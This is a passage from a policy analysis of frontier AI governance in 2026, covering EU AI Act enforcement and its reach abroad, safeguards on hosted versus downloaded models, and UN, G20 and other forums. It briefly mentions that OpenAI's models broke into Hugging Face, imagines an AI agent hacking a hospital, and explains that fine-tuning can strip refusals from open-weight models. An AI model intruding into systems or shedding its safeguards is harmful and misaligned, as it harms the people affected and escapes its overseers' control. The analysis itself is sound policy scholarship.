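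The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though developers of models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August.

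### What the EU delayed and softened

Much of the rest of the Act has been delayed. According to Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days before the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time and changed little of substance.

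The delay did not apply to the duties on frontier models, but the Omnibus did weaken the code. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union. The most detailed safety rules therefore bind only the companies that signed them. Even for those companies, following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. Only a formal European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

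American pressure contributed to the softening. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, mentions both lobbying by technology companies and threats of high tariffs. Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung considered whether Europe might use trade conditions to export its AI rules and found it implausible. They did not discuss whether another power might use trade conditions to change Europe's rules.

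### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a strict rule becomes global only under five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product that is hard to split into different versions.

Europe's market is large enough that developers would not leave to avoid its fines. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that it accounts for 15% to 22% of world spending on AI. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales might make $10 billion of that in Europe, so it would rather pay a maximum fine of $1.5 billion than leave. Belmara, the invented user state, spends $50 million a year on models. If it threatened the same fine, the developer would stop selling there.

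But a developer can withhold a single model without leaving Europe. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so Anthropic could sell Fable 5 there and withhold Mythos 5. Bradford's own example of the limits of market power is a European rule on recyclable car parts. American carmakers, which sold almost nothing in Europe, largely ignored it, while Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold a lot there, followed it.

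The EU has the legal powers to enforce its rules, but the unit that evaluates frontier models had only 36 staff when those powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit. In an open letter summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three policy organisations warn that the most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves. If a developer can satisfy the regulator with an optimistic report, the standard that reaches other countries is no more reliable than that report.

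To spread through the market, European rules also need to be stricter than others in at least one respect, and for frontier models they mostly are. However, they do not require outside testing, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bradford notes that a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following the strictest parts of several laws at once. A developer might then assess risks as the EU requires and undergo the audits Illinois requires, and both practices would apply to the models it offers in the rest of the world.

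The Act applies to models sold in Europe, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model in a data centre in Aravia, the invented host state. A company can move its headquarters or capital to avoid a tax, but it cannot move its European customers. This makes the Act a useful defence against havens, at least when developers want European customers.

### One model or two?

The last condition matters most, and frontier models meet it only in part. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the costs of selling one version or two. Simplified, a company that already complies in Europe will sell the European version abroad if

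sales lost abroad + extra running costs < cost of keeping a separate version

The cost of a separate version depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early or late "forking". Tesla forked late when it limited Autopilot in Europe with a software update to meet European rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

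Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year outside Europe. To meet the European rules, it removes dangerous biological material from its training data. A version that included the material would need another training run costing $500 million, and few customers outside Europe would pay extra for it, so the developer sells the same model everywhere. The developer also adds a cautious filter that blocks some harmless requests. Keeping the filter on outside Europe would reduce sales there by 0.5%, or $200 million a year, while switching it off there would cost perhaps $1 million, so the developer uses the filter only in Europe.

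The numbers are invented, but the example suggests which practices will spread. Changes to training should reach users everywhere, as should fixes for faults found in testing before release, because every copy of the model includes them. Filters can differ by country, and reports to the AI Office reach other countries only if someone passes them on. A developer could also release a model elsewhere before finishing its European testing.

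Developers can also separate customers much more easily by location than by nationality. Anthropic shut down two models for everyone in June because it could not tell foreigners from Americans, but a developer can use IP addresses to tell a user in Europe from a user in Brazil.

### What companies do in practice

There is little direct evidence that companies apply the European measures worldwide. Schwab and colleagues report two views. One is that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk assessment and documentation. The other is that changing the code's safety measures for each market would be expensive because they apply to the model itself. Both can be right, because the first view is about assessment and documentation and the second is about measures applied to the model.

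*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites an analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, with the United States the largest source. These mentions show that companies are aware of the law, but not that they have changed their practices because of it. The article also says that some American firms responded to earlier European rules by redesigning only their European services.

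It is also hard to tell how much of companies' safety practice is due to European rules. Several large developers were testing for dangerous abilities before the EU could enforce its rules, and California has required published safety frameworks since January 2026. The Act may have prompted little of this testing, but a company that now dropped its tests to save time before a launch would risk a fine as well as criticism.

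Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast has therefore held up reasonably well for company behaviour. The draft they analysed had no special duties for general-purpose models, but they correctly saw that lawmakers might add some. They expected European rules to spread abroad through such models if developers could comply only by changing the models fundamentally. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect at the time, and that prediction looks better justified for legislation.

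### What other legislatures copied

When EU governments approved the Act in 2024, they said it "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). Few legislatures have followed. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Peru is the exception, with two AI laws that resemble the Act, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws.

Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance and bills up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU itself. Other governments had mostly borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses, and none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. This selective adoption, also seen with the Basel rules, leaves out the part most important for frontier safety. For example, a law on hiring software protects job applicants but does not require anyone to check whether a model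 can help build a weapon.

| Country | What resembles the EU Act | What is missing on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A law in force, with a capability threshold, a power to designate models, and duties to assess and manage risk | No mention of catastrophic risks; incident reporting only under rules for particular sectors |
| Brazil | A 2023 bill with mandatory duties for developers | The bill has not passed; the binding rules cover courts' own use of AI and synthetic election material |
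| Chile | A 2024 bill with mandatory testing | The bill has not passed, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it |
| Peru | Two AI laws | No definition of general-purpose AI, and no rules on testing it or reporting incidents |

South Korea came closest to the European model. Its law applies to foreign and domestic developers through broad duties on AI businesses. It covers harm to infrastructure, public health, basic rights and financial stability, but not weapons or loss of control, which the European code also covers. A Korean developer could therefore comply without testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the law requires testing at all. They count one of its articles among the binding duties on model developers, but say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such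 a duty.

Brazil's binding rules are much narrower. Courts must assess the AI systems they adopt and have the assessments audited, and anyone who distributes synthetic campaign material also has duties. Both rules come from bodies that already had authority over courts or elections. A developer abroad can ignore them unless it does business in one of those fields.

One expert said that the Chilean government had modelled its bill closely on the EU Act when revising it, and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the revised text at public hearings. The European text was easy to borrow, but in Chile it lacked the political support that had helped it pass in Brussels.

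Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, and both bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Neither had passed by the end of July, and even an accredited auditor in Nairobi would need a foreign developer to open its models for inspection. The EU can insist on this because its market is large, but Kenya would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or join with other countries.

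### Buying a model with its safeguards

Most outside states will get their frontier safety measures by buying access to a model that its maker runs. A hospital in Belmara that uses Fable 5 gets the same trained model as users everywhere else, including its refusals to help with weapons. If Anthropic, the maker, applies its filters and misuse checks worldwide, the hospital gets those too. Anthropic can also fix a fault for all its users at once, as it did when it added a filter in June. Belmara pays nothing extra for these measures and needs no inspectors.

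This gives the channel very wide reach. In some ways it also goes deeper than a copied law, because the safeguards are in operation. But Belmara cannot confirm that they work. It sees only the test results the company publishes, and the company can change the model or its filters without asking. The filters may also be weaker in languages the company rarely tests.

Even the EU has struggled to find out what happens inside these companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where Europe was affected and what the companies had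 changed. Belmara could ask the same questions, but no law would require the companies to answer.

A large buyer can do better by putting conditions in its contracts. Schwab and colleagues describe Japanese procurement guidelines that require checks before the government starts using a generative AI system, and again after a major model update. Central bank guidance in the Emirates calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. These methods need no AI law and bind only companies that want the business. Belmara's ministries could copy the Japanese checks. A supplier might refuse them for a $50 million market, but it would find it harder to refuse several small states buying together.

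The state also has no say in what counts as safe. Bradford rejects the charge that Europe practises "regulatory imperialism", because the EU writes its rules for its own market and their spread is mostly a by-product. But Bradford concedes that foreign companies follow the rules reluctantly and that their governments can do little about it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the theory has come to treat companies' compliance as evidence that European values deserve to prevail. A developer's decision to sell one model worldwide shows that a second would have cost more, but it doesn't show whether people in Belmara agreed to the rule.

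This lack of consent seems a fairly minor problem for rules against helping with biological weapons, since almost any government would want such rules. It is more serious where societies disagree, for example about which political or religious questions a model should refuse to answer.

### What happens to safeguards after a download

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, weaken this channel because buyers can run a capable model that its maker no longer controls. With models as strong as Kimi K3 available, switching no longer means accepting a much worse product. It is harder to establish how many people have switched, because download counts miss copies that users pass on, and a model running on a private server does not have to send usage data to its maker.

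| Safeguard | Model run by its maker | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Stays out | Stays out unless someone retrains the model with it |
| Trained refusals | Remain in place | Present at first, but the user can train them away |
| Filters on questions and answers | Run on the maker's servers | Absent unless the new operator adds them |
| Checks on suspicious customers | The maker can close an account | None by the maker |
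| Repairs after release | Can reach every user at once | Reach only those who install a new version |

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and further training can undo this. Someone who has the parameters can train the model on harmful requests paired with full answers until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model did. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should give longer-lasting protection, because the user would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

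Downloadable models are also harder to fix after release. Anthropic's June filter covered every user of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit. Moonshot could add a similar filter to its online service, but not to copies that people had already downloaded.

Open release also weakens Europe's threat to exclude developers from its market. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-weight models too, but a developer that gives its model away has less European revenue to lose. If the AI Office ordered the developer to withdraw the model, copies would remain on servers in other countries. A developer that also sells a paid service in Europe is easier to influence. It publishes the same parameters worldwide, so if it wants to meet the European standard in Europe, it has a strong reason to meet it everywhere.

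### Independence for outside states

These open-weight models have a large advantage for Belmara because nobody can switch them off. A hospital that had downloaded one before June 2026 could have kept using it while Fable 5 was unavailable. Belmara could also adapt the model to its own language and keep patients' records in the country. Its officials could test the exact version that the hospital uses, and that version would not change unless they changed it. An open-weight model therefore lets an outside state make checks that it cannot make when it buys access.

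Using that advantage takes people and money. Belmara would have to run its own filters, watch for misuse and install fixes, all of which a supplier would otherwise do. It would still need foreign chips and depend on a foreign developer to publish the next version. A state with no one able to do this work might be safer relying on a supplier, even one it cannot inspect, than running a model it never inspects.

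Belmara's health ministry adds little to the risk by using an open model, because a criminal in Belmara can download the same model whatever the ministry uses. Critics of open models sometimes treat a government's decision to use one as part of the danger, but the danger comes mainly from the developer's decision to publish the parameters, in which Belmara has no part. Independence is therefore a good reason for Belmara to use open models, but a weaker reason for developers to publish every model they build.

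Developers could publish models that are good enough for schools and hospitals, and withhold those that are unusually good at attacking software or designing pathogens. Belmara would then be independent for most everyday uses. It would still need a foreign developer's permission to use a model like Mythos 5, which its banks might want for finding flaws in their software before attackers do.

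## International AI forums in 2026 and what outside states asked of them

A hospital in Belmara may depend on a model whose safeguards an American company designed partly to satisfy European officials. Nobody in Belmara had a say in those safeguards, and an international forum is the obvious place to ask for one. Governments had many forums to choose from in 2026, but the ones open to every state decide very little, and the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, opposed giving any of them power over AI.

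| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Frontier safety on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Nothing; it reports on the evidence | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member; 170 countries came to Geneva | Nothing binding; the co-chairs write a summary | Yes, among other themes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 members, led by China | Cooperation between members | It writes no rules on it |
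| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agreed wording that binds nobody | Yes, but Washington wants no new oversight body |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing; it is an appeal | It is the whole subject |
| Paris declaration | Six states, ten companies, four civil-society signatories | Voluntary commitments | It is the whole subject |
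| US-China talks | Two states | Whatever both accept | Yes: incidents, and undefined "guardrails" |

### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 in Geneva, where the panel presented its first assessment. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) puts attendance at 170 countries, nearly nine in ten UN members. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and the two led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI.

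Both want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. These practices are close to those in the American state laws. But the 170 governments did not adopt these proposals, which are the views of two organisers. The outcome of Geneva was a summary by the co-chairs. According to *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026), one of the summary's central themes was interoperability, which means getting separately built national arrangements to work together.

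Finlay complains that the scientists and the diplomats have "no structured way to talk to one another", and wants a formal link between them before the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Finlay also asks the UN to assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. This would be quick, but rich states or companies wrote most of those texts, so outside states would be approving a baseline after writing little of it.

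The panel may be more useful to outside states than the Dialogue. Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, so most depend on what developers and the American and British governments tell them. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that on 21 September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter control of AI. A ministry in Malawi can cite the panel's warning without relying on a company or a rival government. One weakness, which Finlay mentions, is that most AI research happens in private, so the panel's experts presumably have to work largely from what developers choose to publish.

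A government with nobody to send also gains little from the right to attend. In 2027 a small state could attend the New York Dialogue in May, an AI summit in Geneva in June and perhaps another in Japan. It could also take part in the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital governance. Belmara's hypothetical AI office, with $2 million a year, would have to choose between following these talks and doing its work at home. Finlay wants a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel.

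### China's new organisation

China opened its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in the same month as the Geneva Dialogue. It began with 29 members. Schoemaker briefly describes its mandate as cooperation, not rule-making. Joining may therefore bring a state closer to Chinese technology and expertise, but it doesn't give that state a vote on how developers test frontier models.

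The organisation is about the same size as Pax Silica, the American grouping on the AI supply chain, which had 25 signatories in August. Each of the two leading AI powers now has its own grouping. Neither requires members to test a frontier model, audit a developer or report an incident, so an outside state could join both without changing anything it does about frontier safety.

China appears to want any common safety rules to come from the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That position is easy to hold while Washington is certain to refuse such oversight. It would be more credible if China offered to let foreign experts examine its developers.

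Schoemaker objects that groupings like these choose their own members, so a state left out has no standing to complain. Governments with something to trade can tolerate this. The rest wait to be admitted and then accept the terms on offer, which Schoemaker calls "dependency with better access". The states with the least leverage therefore defend the UN most strongly, because they don't need an invitation to take part in it.

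### The G20 and the request to build nothing

The G20 includes the United States, China and several large developing countries, and Wagman thought that such a group could keep up the pressure behind a FATF for AI. The United States chairs the G20 this year and has pushed in the opposite direction. On 1 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, opened a two-day meeting on AI in North Carolina. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create any new institution for governing AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The members agreed on a set of principles, which, like all G20 agreements, are not binding.

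Stan considers the American request effective because it concerns procedure. The United States did not need to persuade anyone that testing before release is a bad idea, because without a body to write a testing rule, the rule's merits never come up. G20 wording also tends to reappear in national debates, so a ministry that would rather not regulate could cite the G20's sentence against new oversight bodies.

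Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia attended the meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. This gave three American companies a more direct voice than Malawi, whose interests the African Union represents along with those of more than fifty other countries.

G20 leaders have created an oversight body before, setting up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States does not want a body of this kind for AI. Around the time of the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

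G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December. Britain then takes over the presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. That would be harder if the Miami text rules out giving anyone the job of maintaining them.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The most demanding text with broad support came from Finland and Norway. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

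- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

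Accounts of its support differ slightly. Aguirre counts 22 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 and the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The signatures match the Finnish count, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

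Eight of the 20 countries belong to the European Union and so helped write the AI Act. Canada, as a G7 member, helped write the Hiroshima code. The other eleven had no vote on either: Australia, Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By this measure, just over half of the supporters are outside states, including Norway, which applies much European law without voting on it.

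They are unusual among outside states, however. None is a least developed country, none is in Latin America or South Asia, and only Kenya and South Africa are in sub-Saharan Africa. Several are rich, and the Emirates hosts large data centres. The list still shows that a strict position on testing can appeal to governments well beyond Europe, which the European Union's own law has not done.

Western leaders seem to have done most of the organising. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a "club of Western presidents and prime ministers" who exchanged text messages about the plan. Støre said Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Kenya and Kazakhstan probably signed on to a document that others had drafted, though they could have refused and lost nothing.

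Carney could answer so quickly partly because the call commits its supporters to so little. Companies are supposed to accept mandatory testing, but no government promises to pass a law requiring it. UN members would only "explore" the proposed institution. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Nearly all the strongest models come from developers based in the first two, so the signatories were mostly asking for tests of products made elsewhere.

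### A smaller group in November

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway went further on 9 November in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). All but France had supported the September call. The declaration commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of human control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results.

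Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. American developers have therefore made safety promises to a group of foreign governments while their own government rejects international oversight. An outside state would gain more from these promises than from the White House Accord, which gives other governments no right to see an audit. For example, a Kenyan official could compare published results from two developers without negotiating with either.

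The usefulness of the results will depend on what the signatories treat as sensitive. A developer that finds its model can help with a biological weapon has good reasons to keep the details secret, but those are the findings a government most needs. The repository could therefore end up containing mostly reassuring results.

Only six states had signed the November text, compared with 20 at the launch of the September one. The lower number may partly reflect reluctance to make more concrete promises, but the declaration remains open to new signatories, and some governments may not have taken part in the talks. Bahrain was the only signatory outside Europe and North America.

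### Washington and Beijing

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs and the Chinese statement as light on detail.

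The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement on safety, while the headline of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite. According to Euronews, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

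Trump appears to be the source of both versions. He told NBC, as quoted by BigGo, that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of "SI" (superintelligence) and would not allow it. The remarks are compatible if Trump would accept minimal rules and nothing stricter. BigGo quotes Xi on trade and relations between the two countries, but not on guardrails. With no definition and only one side's account, there is nothing yet for either country to comply with or for a third country to adopt.

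A real understanding between the two would still spread further than anything the UN could pass. If both governments required developers to test for help with biological weapons before release, nearly every frontier model would undergo the test. Users in Belmara would benefit without any action by their parliament, but they would have had no say in which dangers the test covered. The incident channel has a similar limit. If an AI agent built in California hacked a hospital in Nairobi, nothing announced in September would entitle Kenya to be notified.

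### What outside states said in New York

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix collected the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Most spoke about influence and access, and fewer about making frontier models safe.

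Barbados made the broadest claim to a say in AI rules. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI affects every state and needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados relied on much the same principle about 25 years ago, when it led the resistance to the OECD's list of tax havens. Read strictly, her demand would rule out the AI Act, the Hiroshima code and every American state law as a basis for global standards. A weaker reading, in which states need only a fair chance to comment before a rule reaches them, would be much easier to satisfy.

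South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in shaping the rules and linked it to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo likewise linked its request to its cobalt. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive norms they had little part in creating. Both governments were pointing out that they have something the AI industry needs, which Malawi could not say as easily. South Africa also supported the Finnish-Norwegian call, which its president signed.

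Türkiye wants a binding treaty on AI. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common legal framework was long overdue and called for a UN convention. Every state would have a vote on the text, but negotiations might take as long as those on the UN tax convention. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that led to the tax talks in December 2022, and the final texts are due in 2027. At that pace, falling training costs could make an AI convention out of date before any state ratified it.

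Pakistan's position is the easiest to reconcile with strict safety rules. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The American suspension in June, and the talks about trusted partners that followed, gave outside states good reason to worry about this. A standard could meet the objection if it delayed a dangerous model for everyone, including customers in the developer's own country, until the tests were complete, but not if American companies got the model first while Pakistani hospitals waited for permission. Supporters of the Finnish-Norwegian call accept the point in principle, since they say that oversight should not widen the gap in access, but Pakistan was not among them at the launch.

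Nigeria and Argentina rejected an approach that starts from risk. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading the Nigerian president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, farming and schools. The speech is hard to reconcile with Nigeria's draft AI bill, one of the most demanding that Schwab and colleagues examined. Perhaps the government objects less to regulation than to foreigners deciding how much Nigeria needs.

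President Javier Milei of Argentina opposes early regulation by any government, including his own. In the machine transcript that Jahangir and Hendrix use, he offers AI companies a commitment not to regulate pre-emptively, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and tax incentives. This is close to what a regulatory haven would offer. It matters little while Argentina has no frontier developer, but if a company moved there to escape testing rules at home, the government would already have promised not to impose its own pre-emptively.

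India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has the right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. The American delegation made a similar appeal to national sovereignty at India's AI summit in February. But a model can harm people in countries that had no say in how it was built. National choice therefore works badly for deciding whether a developer may release a model that helps people attack foreign power grids, though it works well for deciding how schools use AI.

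Other governments mainly asked for a share of the benefits. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access, and South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that no country would be excluded. Japan, which helped write the Hiroshima code as a G7 member, pointed to existing rules. Of the eleven governments, only South Africa and Türkiye supported the September call at its launch.

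The following week Trump and the American companies signed the White House Accord. No other government had helped write it, and it was the only new text from the country with the most frontier developers after a week of speeches by more than a hundred delegations. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, writes that governments of the Global South were watching "from the sidelines" as self-regulation became American state policy.

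### Wide membership against demanding rules

Forums that decide by consensus become less likely to agree on anything strict as they grow. Suppose that each state has the same chance p of accepting a proposed rule, and that each decides independently. The chance that all n states accept it is:

pⁿ

If each state independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a rule, the chance that all of them agree is 94% for six states, 82% for 20, and 18% for the 170 countries that went to Geneva. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement therefore have to weaken the rule until almost no country could object to it.

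Many governments follow a regional group instead of deciding independently, so 170 countries may behave more like fifteen or twenty blocs, and the chance of agreement is higher than the formula's estimate. Governments also differ in how willing they are to agree. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If there is a one in ten chance that the United States would accept mandatory testing, a consensus forum that includes it has at most a one in ten chance of adopting such testing, however many members it has.

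States have tried two ways around this problem, either outside AI or in its early stages. A forum can vote, as UN members did on the tax talks, though a majority could not make the United States ratify a demanding AI convention. Willing states can also go ahead without the reluctant ones, as the Paris signatories did. The signatories agreed on more specific promises, but they have no authority over most frontier developers and must rely on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to join voluntarily.

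Unlike the other forums, the Security Council can bind every UN member. On 23 September it heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, who called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But Britain, France, Russia, the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Because the last two are the main home countries of frontier developers, the Council can require of those developers only what both of their governments already accept.

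The conflict is less severe if members have different duties. A forum could let all 193 states vote on which capabilities are dangerous, but place the duties to test, audit and report only on the few countries where developers train frontier models. Belmara would have a vote and pay almost nothing. The institution proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian call could work like this, because its supporters want it to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. Host states and states with developers would have to accept rules that countries in neither group had helped to set, which is roughly the reverse of poor countries' complaint about FATF. Host states and states with developers would be well placed to refuse those rules.

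### Does a seat lead to compliance?

Supporters of wide forums argue that even a vague agreement is worth having because governments that help write a rule are more likely to follow it. These governments can warn the others in time if they lack the means to meet a requirement, their officials learn how the rule works, and opponents at home find it harder to dismiss the rule as a foreign imposition.

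Critics answer that governments with a seat at these forums mostly issue statements. A president can sign an appeal in New York and get credit for it even if the responsible ministry has nobody to test AI systems and no draft law. Nobody checks afterwards what a government has done, so one that does nothing looks the same as one that tries.

The record from finance gives only limited support to the first view. Brazil, China and South Korea were adopting Basel rules before they joined the committee, so their seats cannot explain why they began. The United States has had a seat throughout and is almost four years late with the final parts of Basel III. South Africa and Türkiye were FATF members when it grey-listed them. On tax, Kenya and Nigeria joined the OECD's Inclusive Framework and then refused its 2021 deal, although having a say includes being able to refuse.

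There is also some evidence from AI itself. In November 2023 governments at a British summit endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control. A UK government press release lists nine of the endorsing countries: Brazil, France, India, Ireland, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A third of these nine (Ireland, Kenya and the Emirates) supported the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, compared with 17 of the other 184 UN members, or about 9%.

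The difference could mean that taking part in 2023 made governments more willing to support strict rules, or that Britain invited states that already cared about the subject. Nine countries are too few to tell which, particularly when a press office chose which ones to name. And Nigeria endorsed a declaration on frontier risks in 2023 but was warning against paranoia in 2026.

Schoemaker proposes peer review as a way to get participating states to change their behaviour. Under the UN's Universal Periodic Review, for example, governments examine each other's human rights records, and the IMF regularly reviews its members' economies. Schoemaker argues that such reviews have influenced states despite not being binding. FATF also began with peer review, but its members later added public lists because some states continued to fall short.

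None of the AI forums yet reviews whether its members do what they have endorsed. The Paris declaration offers the earliest chance to check, because the six governments and ten companies that signed it promised to publish an evaluation in the common format. By the time the Global Dialogue opens in New York in May, outsiders will be able to count how many have done so.

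## Regional agreements, safety institutes and technical help

A regional group has far fewer governments to persuade than a UN forum, and its members often trade heavily with one another. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a good test of whether these conditions help AI rules spread. Its eleven members signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026.

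### What ASEAN signed

Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Singapore's trade ministry expects it to take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027.

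That date may not hold for every member. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. The day after the signing, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) reported that neither the text nor a ratification procedure could be found in news agency reports or on a Singaporean government page.

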